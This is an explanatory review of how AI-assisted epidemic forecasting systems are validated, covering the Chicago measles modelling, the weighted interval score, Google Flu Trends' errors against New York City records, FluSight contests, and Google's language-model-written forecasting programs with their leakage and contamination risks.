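# Evaluating AI-assisted epidemic forecasting and intervention recommendation in cities: what validation studies have shown

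## What these systems do and how they can be tested

Epidemic forecasting uses case reports, hospital admissions and similar data to estimate how an infectious disease will spread in the coming days or weeks. Health departments use forecasts to plan beds, staff and vaccine supplies. Newer systems, many of them based on artificial intelligence (AI), also simulate the effects of a policy, and some recommend where to test, spray, impose restrictions or send help. Tests of these systems have ranged from comparing Google's flu estimates with New York City's own records to running a randomised trial in 52 Chinese disease-control centres.

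Reports of such tests often don't separate whether a forecast was accurate, whether a recommendation was good, and whether anyone was healthier because of it. Success on one is weak evidence of success on the others.

### Three jobs in one outbreak

On 4 March 2024 the Chicago Department of Public Health learned of a suspected measles case in a shelter for newly arrived migrants. The shelter housed 1,877 people, and some rooms held 500 or more. Health workers gave 882 doses of vaccine there between 8 and 10 March. By mid-May the outbreak had reached 52 residents, three staff members and two people with links to the shelter. *Real-Time Use of a Dynamic Model* (Masters, Holmdahl and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) modelled the outbreak as it happened. The model did not use AI, and a shelter is much smaller than a city, but the episode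 involved all three jobs that AI systems now do.

A *forecast* assigns probabilities to the possible courses of an epidemic. For example, with data up to 18 March, when 18 residents had measles, the model's median forecast was a final total of 38 residents. A week later, after 29 more cases, the median had risen to 60. The actual total was 52.

A *scenario projection* describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. Masters and colleagues ran the model with different starting dates for vaccination. With no vaccination and no active search for cases, the chance of an outbreak of 100 cases or more was 69%. When both measures began on 8 March, as actually happened, the chance was 1%, and when vaccination began a week later, it was 8%. Scenario projections can extend much further ahead than forecasts. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which *Redefining pandemic preparedness* covers,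 collects projections for 3 to 24 months, each conditional on assumptions such as the vaccination rate or the arrival of a new variant.

A *recommendation* is a system's proposal of which action to take, where, and for whom. In Chicago, people at the health department did this, using the modelling results to argue for a second round of doses and to recommend that shelter staff and essential visitors show evidence of immunity. An AI recommender would produce that kind of advice directly, for example as a ranked list of shelters to vaccinate next.

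The drop from 69% to 1% compares vaccination with no vaccination inside the model, so it does not measure whether the modelling itself made anyone healthier. The main vaccination drive ended on 10 March, a day before the earliest forecast that Masters and colleagues list. Any benefit from the modelling must have come later, through the second doses and better planning, and they did not try to measure it.

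### How the models work

The Chicago model was a *compartment model*. Models of this family sort a population into groups, in the simplest version susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), and move people between the groups by equations. If S, I and R are shares of the population, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

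Here β measures how fast infection passes between people and γ how fast infected people recover, so 1/γ is the average length of an infection. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the number of people a single case would infect if everyone were susceptible. Infections grow while R₀ × S is above 1. The Chicago data fitted an R₀ of 25, so in this simple version of the model infections would start to fall only once fewer than 1 in 25 residents (4%) were still susceptible. For seasonal flu, *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* gives an average R₀ of 1.3, which puts the threshold at 77%.

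These equations can represent the effects of policies. In Chicago the search for cases shortened the average infectious period from 5 days to 3.8, which raises γ and lowers R₀ by about a quarter. Compartment models therefore suit what-if questions, but Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, call them "notoriously poor at forecasting" because real epidemics soon depart from the models' assumptions. That seems too strong, at least for flu. In the 2022–23 round of FluSight, the CDC's flu forecasting challenge, a mechanistic model of this kind had the best score.

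*Statistical and machine-learning models* forecast from patterns in past data, without representing how infection spreads. The simplest predict next week's count as a weighted sum of recent weeks' counts, and the most elaborate are large neural networks. Some developers now pretrain a network on many diseases, then adjust it to a new one that has little data. CAPE, discussed in *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (Lau, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026), was pretrained on 17 diseases. The pretraining data for the flu forecasting models in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) included Californian road traffic. Lau and colleagues point out that behaviour, immunity, policy and reporting all shift during an epidemic, so a model that did well on historical data can make confident but wrong forecasts of the next wave.

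*Language-model systems*, which use the technology behind chatbots, have at least three roles. Some make forecasts. PandemicLLM, one of the tools in *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*, combines case counts with genomic, policy and demographic data to predict hospitalisation trends one to three weeks ahead. Others simulate residents. *Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making* (Kraemer, Tornimbene and colleagues, 2026), a report on a World Health Organization forum, describes such populations, on which planners can try out a school closure. A third group does an analyst's work, running the models and drafting warnings or advice.

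An *ensemble* is a forecast that combines the forecasts of several models. The FluSight ensemble takes the median of the eligible models' forecasts. Ensembles are useful mainly because nobody knows beforehand which model will do best. The gain in accuracy is often small. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) note that the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble was only 1% more accurate than the best single model. They attribute this to shared errors, and found an average correlation between errors of about 0.60 among the COVID-19 case models they examined. Averaging 28 equally good, unbiased models would cut the typical error by 81% if their errors were independent, but by only 22% if the correlation between every pair were 0.6.

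### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probabilistic epidemic forecast is the *weighted interval score*, or WIS, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) set out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. A forecaster supplies a median m and several intervals, each with a stated probability of containing the outcome. Take an interval from l to u with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. If the outcome turns out to be y, the interval's score is

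$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ l - y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ y - u).$$

The forecaster pays for the width of the interval, and pays again, more steeply for a 95% interval than for a 50% one, if the outcome falls outside. The WIS combines K such intervals with the error of the median:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

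Suppose a forecast of next week's hospital admissions has a median of 100, a 50% interval of 80 to 130 and a 95% interval of 50 to 200, and 150 people are then admitted.

- The median is off by 50, which contributes ½ × 50 = 25.
- The 50% interval is 50 wide and misses by 20, so its score is 50 + 4 × 20 = 130. Its weight is 0.25, which gives 32.5.
- The 95% interval is 150 wide and contains the outcome, so its score is 150. Its weight is 0.025, which gives 3.75.

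The sum is 61.25, and dividing it by 2.5 (two intervals plus a half) gives a WIS of 24.5 admissions. Lower scores are better.

A more confident forecaster with the same median might have given intervals of 95 to 105 and 85 to 115. If 150 people turn up, that forecast scores 43.3, much worse than the cautious forecast's 24.5. If exactly 100 had turned up, the confident forecast would have scored 1.3 and the cautious one 6.5. Narrow intervals improve the score only when they are right, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

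A WIS of 24.5 means little alone, because errors grow with the size of the epidemic. Evaluators therefore compare it with the WIS of a *baseline model*, a simple rule that a useful forecast must beat. The FluSight baseline takes last week's admissions as its median for each of the next four weeks, and sets its intervals from the size of past week-to-week changes. Dividing a model's WIS by the baseline's gives the *relative WIS*, and a figure below 1 means better than the baseline. If the baseline had scored 35 in the example, the relative WIS would be 0.7. (Where teams have skipped some weeks or places, evaluators first compare each pair of models on the forecasts that both made.)

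*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* shows why the ratio is needed. The second season was far larger, so the ensemble's average WIS rose from 13.86 to 51.72, but its relative WIS improved slightly, from 0.82 to 0.77. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 did in the second. These forecasts were for US states and territories, where counts are larger than in most cities.

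*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's stated interval; 95% intervals should contain 95% of them. In 2022–23 the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. In the worst weeks, coverage fell to 29% one week ahead and 15% four weeks ahead. These lows came when admissions were changing fast, which is when a health department most needs the forecast. Masters and colleagues list five weekly forecasts for Chicago, each with a range covering the middle half of the simulations, and none of the ranges contains the final total of 52. The five forecasts are not independent tests, because they all predict the same total, but the cause of the misses is fairly clear. The ranges accounted for chance but not for uncertainty about the model's parameters.

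### From old data to randomised trials

Tests of whether a system does good in the world rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest evidence: retrospective test, prospective test, trial in a simulator, comparison without randomisation, randomised trial. The ranking is rough because the tests measure different things. A prospective test is better evidence of a forecast's accuracy than any simulator trial, which ranks higher here only because actions can be tried out in a simulator.

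A *retrospective test* is run on past data after the outcome is known. *EpiGuard* (2026), on an AI-agent platform for early warning, is typical. Its developers split weekly US and Chinese disease data by date into training, tuning and test sets in a 6:2:2 ratio, and scored forecasts four weeks ahead. Such tests need few resources and can cover many years, but knowledge of the outcome can leak in. The archive may hold corrected figures that no forecaster had at the time, and developers can keep adjusting a system until it does well on the test period. A language model may also recognise a famous epidemic and draw on what it learned about it in training. One check is to disguise the epidemic, as in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), where the researchers removed the name of France from the prompts and turned the numbers into verbal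 categories.

In a *prospective test* the forecaster records the forecast before the outcome is known, which prevents most leaks of later information into the forecast. Forecast hubs exist largely to run such tests. They collect forecasts in rounds, usually weekly, in a fixed format that lets anyone score them against later data (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025, *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*). The Chicago figures fall between retrospective and prospective tests. The CDC ran its model several times a week during the outbreak, but the published forecasts come from the final version of the model, applied afterwards to the data of each date.

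A prospective test can establish that a forecast was accurate in the period it covers, but it is harder to tell whether the forecast was useful. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, propose a score that accounts for the forecast's purpose by using a threshold that depends on the decision being made.

Actions are also hard to test because nobody can directly observe the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened had a different action been taken. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, St. Louis closed its schools and gathering places early, Philadelphia did so late, and St. Louis fared much better. *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* (Jalali, Peterson and Galbadage, 2020) treats them as the two model cities of that pandemic. But Philadelphia's deaths are not a reliable measure of what would have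 happened in St. Louis without the early closures, because the virus reached Philadelphia earlier and the two cities differed in many other ways. The gap in deaths reflects these differences as well as the effect of the closures.

A *simulator*, a computer model of an epidemic, can run the same artificial city with and without a policy. This makes it easy to compare hundreds of policies, including ones too risky to try in a real city. The results are only as accurate as the simulator, which is hard to check because real conditions can differ from those it assumed. Howerton and Lessler (2025) explain this difficulty in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*. Suppose a model projects 100 hospital admissions if 60% of people get vaccinated, but 70% do and the city records 100 admissions. The projection looks perfect, but 60% vaccination might have led to 130 admissions, in which case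 the model was 30 too low and the higher uptake hid the error. They suggest using natural variation between places to estimate what would have happened under the assumed conditions, then scoring the model against that estimate. This works only where there are many places to compare.

A *comparison without randomisation* looks at real places or people that were treated differently for reasons other than chance. It measures real health outcomes, which no simulator does, but the groups may have differed from the start. Such comparisons can reach very different conclusions, as studies of the 1918 pandemic show. *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics* summarises a study by Bootsma and a colleague, which estimated that social distancing reduced deaths in US cities by 10 to 30%. An earlier report, cited in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures*,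 found no demonstrable effect from closing schools, churches and theatres in urban areas.

A *randomised trial* assigns the treatment at random, so the groups differ only by chance and the comparison group can stand in for the counterfactual. Because infections spread between neighbours, treating one person changes the risk for others. Trials in this field are therefore often *cluster-randomised*, with whole groups, such as districts or health offices, assigned together. A trial can show that a system improved health, but most measure something easier to observe, such as the quality of officials' reports. A trial with few clusters can easily miss a real effect.

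### Why cities are hard

Most of the best evidence comes from states and countries, and it applies less well to cities, partly because chance has a larger relative effect on small counts. If admissions vary as independent random events do, a weekly count that averages 1,000 will typically differ from that average by about 32, or 3%, while a count that averages 10 will typically differ by about 3, or 32%. No model can forecast this random variation. In the Chicago simulations with no intervention, 24% of runs produced no further cases and 69% produced 100 or more, although every run used the same parameters.

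Commuters can also catch an infection where they work but be counted where they live, and city hospitals admit patients from surrounding counties. Forecasters therefore often choose the *metropolitan area*, meaning a city and its commuter belt. In the United States, they approximate it with Health Service Areas, which are groups of counties that share hospitals.

The data also arrive late and change afterwards. Brouwer and colleagues advise modellers to drop the most recent days of case reports because they are incomplete. In the FluSight data for 2022–23, 83% of the revisions to weekly admissions in states and territories were smaller than 10. A revision of nine is under 2% of the total for a state with 500 admissions, but nearly half for a city with 20.

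Finally, policies change together. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, Hong Kong closed schools and swimming pools, cancelled sports events, and disinfected taxis and buses, and much of the population began wearing masks. Influenza and other respiratory infections apparently declined, according to the same review of nonpharmaceutical interventions. Data from one city in one epidemic cannot show how much of the decline came from masks and how much from school closures.

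## Google Flu Trends, checked against New York City's own records

Google announced Flu Trends on 11 November 2008, according to its blog post from the following day, *How we help track flu trends* (2008). The service estimated flu levels from what people typed into Google's search engine. Its selling point was speed. The CDC collects weekly reports from a network of health care providers on the share of patient visits for *influenza-like illness* (ILI), meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. These reports took one to two weeks to appear, while Google could produce an estimate in about a day. Such an estimate of the current level of illness is called a *nowcast*.

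### How Google chose the search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method. They began with weekly counts of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States, and divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week. They then fitted a model with a single input:

$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon.$$

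P is the share of doctor visits for ILI, Q is the share of searches related to flu, ε is the error, and logit(x) is the natural log of x/(1 − x).

To decide which searches should count towards Q, Google tested each of the 50 million queries separately in each of nine US regions, and ranked the queries by how closely the resulting estimates followed the CDC's figures. The ranking ignored whether a query was about flu. The team then added up the highest-ranked queries and found that the top 45 gave the best fit. All 45 concerned flu or related illnesses, but 19 of the next 55 did not. One of those 19 was "high school basketball", which ranked highly because the basketball season overlaps with the flu season.

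The team fitted the final model to 128 weeks of data in each of the nine regions, 1,152 data points in all. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures. The team then tested the model on 42 later weeks per region, from March 2007 to May 2008, which it had kept out of every earlier step. The average correlation for those weeks was 0.97, and no region was below 0.92. For Utah, the only state the team checked, the correlation was 0.90.

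This was a respectable retrospective test, but it had two weaknesses. The 42 weeks contained only one, ordinary flu season. The test also relied on correlation, which measures whether two curves rise and fall together regardless of their heights, so an estimate that was exactly double the true figure every week would have a correlation of 1.

### What New York's emergency departments recorded

New York City was a good place to check the live service because its health department already received daily data from emergency departments, covering more than 95% of the city's emergency visits since 2008. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with these records from 2003 to 2013, and with the CDC's figures for the whole country and the Mid-Atlantic states. The city's records were available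 in about a day, so in New York Google's estimates were no faster than the official data.

They measured fit with R², the share of the variation in one series explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. The original model's national R² fell from 0.91 in the period Google had used for fitting to 0.64 afterwards. It fell from 0.79 to 0.27 in the Mid-Atlantic and from 0.89 to 0.03 in New York. The New York comparison set Google's estimates for the state against the city's records, but this mismatch also existed in the fitting period, when R² was 0.89.

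The collapse came mostly from the 2009 pandemic. In late April a new H1N1 flu virus turned up in Queens, and New York had its largest epidemic of the decade, but Google's estimates barely changed. Google released a rebuilt model that September, fitted partly to data from the spring wave. In the table of New York results, "excess" illness is the amount above the level expected for the time of year, added up over the epidemic.

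| Epidemic | Google model | Peak ILI share, city records | Peak ILI share, Google | Google's excess ÷ recorded excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original, live | 14.3% | 1.4% | 0.02 |
| Spring 2009 | Rebuilt, applied afterwards | 14.3% | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Autumn 2009 | Rebuilt, live from September | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.92 |
| 2012–13 season | Rebuilt, live | 5.9% | 12.7% | 2.96 |

Estimates from the same Google model were slightly under the city's figure in autumn 2009 but three times the city's figure in 2012–13. Google was estimating the share of doctor visits and New York was recording the share of emergency visits, but that difference would explain only a steady gap. Google's estimates also peaked three weeks before the city's records did in autumn 2009. In 2012–13 they showed the epidemic starting 11 weeks early, although they got the peak week right.

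The rebuilt model's R² for New York was highest in 2012–13, at 0.94, even though that season also had the largest overestimate. The correlation also depends on which weeks are included. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reported a national correlation of only 0.29 for the original model in the first pandemic wave. Olson and colleagues got an R² of 0.91 for nearly the same period. Cook and colleagues had left out two weeks of intense media attention around the start of May, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

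The New York results are the clearest evidence that a good fit to past data does not predict live performance. The original model fitted past data very well and then failed in live use. Even the held-out test on the 2007–08 season did not reveal the problem, because that season was much like those before it. The rebuilt model fitted the city's past data poorly (an R² of 0.51) but then tracked the rises and falls in flu fairly well (0.77), though it got the overall level wrong.

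Google's engineers intended the estimates partly to help officials decide how to stock and distribute vaccine. A New York official who accepted them without adjustment in January 2013 would have planned for a far larger epidemic than the city had. None of these studies measured whether any official used the estimates this way.

### Why the estimates went wrong

The first cause was the selection of search terms. Google compared 50 million candidate queries with 1,152 data points, but flu rises and falls at roughly the same time in all nine regions, so in effect there were only four winters to match. If an irrelevant query had even a one-in-a-million chance of matching them well, about 50 irrelevant queries would do so, more than the 45 queries in the model.

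Google's team reduced this risk by requiring a good fit across all regions, and the 45 queries it chose were all medical, but many were only loosely connected with flu. According to Cook and colleagues, queries about complications, such as the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 42% of the original model's search volume. These queries worked well as long as flu came in winter. In 2009 people searched less for bronchitis and pneumonia than the earlier pattern implied, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC's data closely.

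The rebuilt model had about 160 queries, and those containing the word "flu" made up 38% of its search volume, up from 2%. This may have replaced one problem with another, since healthy people also search for "flu" when it is in the news. The team had warned in 2009 that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates. In the week starting 13 January 2013, Google's national estimate was 10.56% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. In *Google Disease Trends*, Google's explanation of the error, Copeland, Romano and colleagues blamed heavy media coverage. The system had a filter for sudden jumps in searching, but its designers had built it for spikes of three to seven days, and the extra searching in 2012–13 lasted all season.

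News coverage can't fully explain the overestimates, though. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues point out in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the first week of 2012, well before the coverage that Google blamed, the estimate was already about 65% above the CDC's. They also argue that the model had handled the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu scare of 2009, both widely covered in the news. I find that argument weaker, because Google had fitted the rebuilt model to data from both periods.

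Lazer and colleagues think a more likely cause, at least in part, was changes to Google's own search engine. By June 2011 Google was suggesting additional searches to its users, and by February 2012 it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Someone who looked up the flu might then click through to a search for flu remedies, which would raise the number of flu-related searches even if no more people were sick. The dates fit the start of the overestimates, but outsiders could not test the idea directly because Google never published its list of terms. Google had a reason to keep the list secret, since searches for one of the queries rose immediately after the *New York Times* printed it in 2008.

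Finally, Google did not routinely recalibrate the model. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, acknowledges that Google used CDC data to fit the model initially and then ignored them during the season. Google's accounts conflict on how often it refitted the model. Cook and colleagues and Stefansen describe yearly updates, while Copeland and colleagues report only one update between 2008 and the 2012–13 season. Yet the errors were easy to spot, because overestimates tended to occur in consecutive weeks.

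Retraining alone would have fixed only part of the problem. Copeland and colleagues tested several alternatives on the worst week of January 2013. The same model, retrained on data up to 2012, gave 8.21% instead of 10.56%. Elastic net, a type of regression that gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights of less useful queries, gave 5.82%, still above the CDC's 4.52%. Google changed the live model for 2013–14, and the estimates improved, but they were too high in 23 of 31 weeks and peaked about 30% above the CDC's figure. Lazer and colleagues found that they were not significantly better than a simple projection from two-week-old CDC data.

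### Adding the official figures back in

Searches did contain useful information about flu. When Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates for 2013–14 with older CDC data and Google's recent errors, the average national error fell from 0.211 to 0.085 percentage points. The national improvement was not statistically significant because the data covered only thirty weeks, but the improvement across ten regions was significant.

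The best-known model of this kind is ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data), from Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. In simplified form, it estimates this week's flu level as

$$\hat{y}_t = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{52} \alpha_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_{k=1}^{100} \beta_k X_{k,t},$$

where the y terms are the CDC's figures for the past 52 weeks and X is the search volume of each of 100 queries. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, so most of them become zero, and on average only 14 queries remained in use. ARGO repeats the fitting every week on the latest two years of data. If a query stops tracking flu, its weight shrinks.

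Yang and colleagues tested ARGO retrospectively on national data from 2009 to 2015. Its typical error was 0.61 times that of a baseline model that repeats last week's figure. The error of Flu Trends was 2.2 times the baseline's overall and 4.5 times in 2012–13. The results barely changed when they repeated the test using only the CDC figures available at the time, before later revisions. ARGO still depends on the search engine, so a change to the engine could make the estimates less accurate until the model's weights adjust.

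Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, partly defend the original service. They note that critics had judged it against the CDC's final figures, although officials at the time had only preliminary ones, which also contained errors. Outside 2012–13, the mean squared error of Flu Trends was still 2.5 times that of the preliminary figures. Correcting Google's estimates with recent CDC data cut their mean squared error by 44%, making it lower than that of a one-week-ahead estimate from CDC data alone. In 2012–13 the correction removed 89% of the error, but the estimate from CDC data alone would still have been more accurate (0.43 against 0.62).

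Google closed the public site in August 2015 and announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that its search data would go to research partners, including Boston Children's Hospital. Researchers there then led a test of ARGO in Greater Boston. In *Accurate Influenza Monitoring and Forecasting Using Novel Internet Data Streams*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate the ILI share of the area's emergency visits from 2012 to 2017.

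Google reports a query's volume as zero when too few people search for it, and this happened so often at the city scale that the team had to drop 83 of its 133 queries. With the remaining queries, ARGO's typical error was 23% below that of the same-as-last-week baseline. Yang and colleagues had found a 39% reduction nationally, though for different years. The old Flu Trends estimates, rescaled to Boston's figures, beat the baseline in only one of three seasons, 2012–13, when a large epidemic made last week's figure a poor predictor.

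Electronic health records from doctors' practices did slightly better than searches, even though they covered all of Massachusetts. An ensemble of seven models had an error 43% below the baseline's. In the 2016–17 season, which the team had held back for a final check, the error was 32% below the baseline's for the ensemble and 14% below for ARGO with Google data.

These figures are all for nowcasts. Adding search data to Boston's flu history did not improve forecasts one week ahead. The mean squared error was 6.1 times the ensemble's with the search data and 4.6 times without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

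## The 2025-26 US flu season: forecasting models written by AI against expert teams

Ten years after closing the public version of Flu Trends, Google returned to forecasting flu. In November 2025 it began submitting weekly forecasts, produced by programs that a language model had written, to FluSight, the CDC's flu forecasting contest. On 30 September 2026 it announced that its model had finished first. The test was much stricter than any Google had set for Flu Trends, because Google had to submit every forecast before anyone knew the outcome, in the same format as more than 30 other teams, and the CDC did the scoring.

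### How the forecast hubs work

The CDC has run FluSight every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was hardly any flu. Teams from universities, companies and government agencies forecast weekly hospital admissions for confirmed flu in each state, Washington DC and the whole country. The forecasts cover the current week, whose reports have not yet come in, and the next three weeks. The *FluSight forecast hub*, the online repository that holds the entries, also takes forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to flu.

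The COVID-19 Forecast Hub works in much the same way for COVID-19 admissions, but it runs all year. The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics now coordinates it and combines the entries into a single ensemble forecast, according to *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season*. A newer hub covers respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common infection that can be dangerous for babies and older people.

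Teams submit their forecasts by a Wednesday deadline each week. For each place and each week ahead, a team gives 23 numbers: a median and the two ends of 11 intervals, from narrow to very wide. In the COVID-19 hub, with 52 jurisdictions and four weeks, that makes 4,784 numbers per round. The public repository records when each file arrived, so a team can't improve a forecast afterwards without others being able to tell. The CDC then combines the eligible entries into the official ensemble, which it uses in its public messages about the season.

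After the season ends, the CDC takes the logarithm of the forecast and actual admissions, then scores the entries with the relative WIS. Suppose a team forecasts 1,800 admissions in a large state that has 2,000, and 10 in a small state that has 20. The first error is 20 times as large as the second in plain counts, but the second is more than six times as large in logarithms, because that forecast was half the true figure while the first was only 10% too low. Without the logarithm, a few populous states would largely decide the ranking. In 2023–24 the CDC also left national forecasts out of the average because the national numbers are much larger than any state's.

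In 2025–26, 34 teams entered 53 models, and the CDC ranked only the 39 models with at least 75% of their forecasts submitted. Without this minimum, a team could improve its rank by forecasting only in weeks that were easy to predict.

### The record before 2025

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared ten seasons of FluSight entries up to 2024–25. In the six seasons before the pandemic, when teams forecast the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones. In the later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, no type of model was consistently better. The official ensemble ranked among the best forecasts every year. Teams also tended to be more accurate the longer they had taken part, though the trend was statistically significant in only four seasons.

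The ensemble was hardest to beat in 2023–24, when only one of 28 models outscored it, according to the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*. That model was UMass-flusion, a machine-learning model from the University of Massachusetts that combines several sources of flu data. Nine models did worse than the baseline. In Europe, the RespiCast hub collects forecasts for 26 countries. Its ensemble also beat the baseline in 2023–24 and 2024–25, but its prediction intervals were too narrow, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025).

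Teams had been entering AI models in these contests for years before Google entered its language model. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lessler, 2026) describes Influpaint, which uses the technique behind AI image generators. It treats a flu season as a picture, with weeks along one side, places along the other and colour showing the number of admissions. To forecast, it fills in the part of the picture that hasn't happened yet. The best version was trained on 30% real data and 70% simulated epidemics. On past data it was competitive with the leading ensembles. In live FluSight rounds from 2022 to 2025 it improved a lot from one season to the next, and by 2024–25 it was highly accurate but somewhat overconfident. Testing on past data alone would have missed both the weaker early results and the overconfidence.

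Google had also run an earlier live test. In 2021 its researchers published forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, cases and hospital admissions for US states and counties and for Japanese prefectures, using a compartment model whose rates a machine-learning system adjusted. During the prospective period, the average error in the national forecasts of new deaths stayed below 8% in the United States and below 29% in Japan. Those figures are hard to judge on their own, because a forecast that repeats last week's number can also have a small error when an epidemic moves slowly. Forecasting hubs make errors easier to judge by comparing every team with the same baseline over the same weeks.

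### How a language model writes a forecasting model

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system designed for any task in which a computer can score the answer. The team developed ERA on 16 practice competitions from Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to write the best predictive model, and tried it on genomics, brain activity in fish and satellite images as well as epidemics.

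For forecasting, it works roughly like this:

1. A language model receives a description of the task, often with a research idea attached, such as a summary of a published method.
2. It writes a complete forecasting program.
3. The system runs the program on past data, in an isolated environment, and computes its score.
4. The system picks one of the programs written so far and asks the language model to rewrite it to get a better score. The new program becomes a branch of the old one, so over many rounds the attempts form a tree.

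The choice in step 4 matters a lot. If the system always rewrote the best program so far, it would soon get stuck making tiny improvements to one idea. If it chose at random, it would waste most of its effort on bad ideas. ERA uses a rule from game-playing AI that balances the two. In a simplified form, each program gets a priority of

$$Q + c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n},$$

where Q is the program's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, n is the number of times the system has already gone back to it, N is the total number of attempts and c is a constant. The system picks the program with the highest priority.

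Say the system has made 100 attempts and c is 0.1. Program A has a quality of 0.9, but the system has gone back to it 40 times, so its priority is 0.9 + 0.1 × 10/41, or 0.92. Program B has a quality of 0.7, but the system has gone back to it 3 times, so its priority is 0.7 + 0.1 × 10/4, or 0.95. The system therefore rewrites B. B's bonus will shrink over the next few attempts, and the system will return to A unless one of the rewrites turns out well.

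On the Kaggle competitions, this search did substantially better than a single attempt by the language model, and better than the best of 1,000 separate attempts. Aygün and colleagues attribute the gain to the search's ability to backtrack when a series of rewrites stops bringing improvement.

The language model writes ordinary code that forecasts hospital admissions, and an epidemiologist can read that code to see what it assumes. The system can take ideas from papers and from public descriptions of rival teams' models, and a language model can merge the principles of two existing methods into instructions for a hybrid. A good deal of human expertise therefore goes into the programs before the search begins.

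### A test on a season that was already over

The first epidemiological test of ERA, published in September 2025, used the 2024–25 COVID-19 season. For each forecasting period, the system searched for the program that did best on the preceding six weeks, then used it to forecast the weeks that followed. ERA's average weighted interval score (WIS; lower is better) was 26, about 10% lower than the 29 of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's official ensemble. ERA's forecasts also scored lower than the ensemble's in most states.

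Aygün and colleagues then used ERA to rebuild eight of the hub's existing models from their short public descriptions. Six of the copies scored better than the originals, and the other two lacked outside data that the original teams had used. After adding hybrids and new ideas, they had 14 models that beat the official ensemble and every individual entry.

This was impressive, but the comparison favoured Google in several ways. The human teams made their forecasts live from each week's first reports, while Google ran its test on data available on 1 May 2025, after hospitals had had months to correct the early figures. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examines this kind of leak and cites Google's system. Some of the advantage of the six rebuilt models could come from cleaner data. The 14 winning models were also identified only after the event, whereas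 a health department would have had to choose a model in advance.

Leakage may also come from the language model, whose training text may include news reports of the epidemic, official summaries of the season, and the data and scores that the hubs publish. Researchers call this *contamination*.

The risk is greatest when the language model makes the forecast itself. PandemicLLM, published in 2025 by researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, takes much of its input as text and predicts whether a state's COVID-19 admissions will rise, fall or stay stable. It did better than existing models when its developers tested it on all 50 states over 19 months, all of them in the past. But they had built it on Llama 2, a language model from Meta whose training text ran into 2022, and that text may have covered some of the waves PandemicLLM was supposed to predict. The scores can't show whether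 it did, because a model could score well by recalling a wave instead of predicting it.

The danger is subtler with ERA because the language model only writes code. The model could still favour a method described as successful that season in text it had processed, or choose a default setting, such as the usual week of the peak, that happens to suit the test period. Nobody has shown that this happened in Google's test, but it would be hard to detect because a sensible epidemiologist might choose the same setting for good reasons.

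Time-series foundation models, which developers pretrain on data from many fields, have the same problem with numerical data. The CDC's weekly record of flu-like illness is one of the standard public datasets for comparing these models, so a model may have trained on the same seasons that an evaluator later uses to test it. A high score on past flu data is therefore weak evidence unless the evaluator knows exactly what the pretraining data included.

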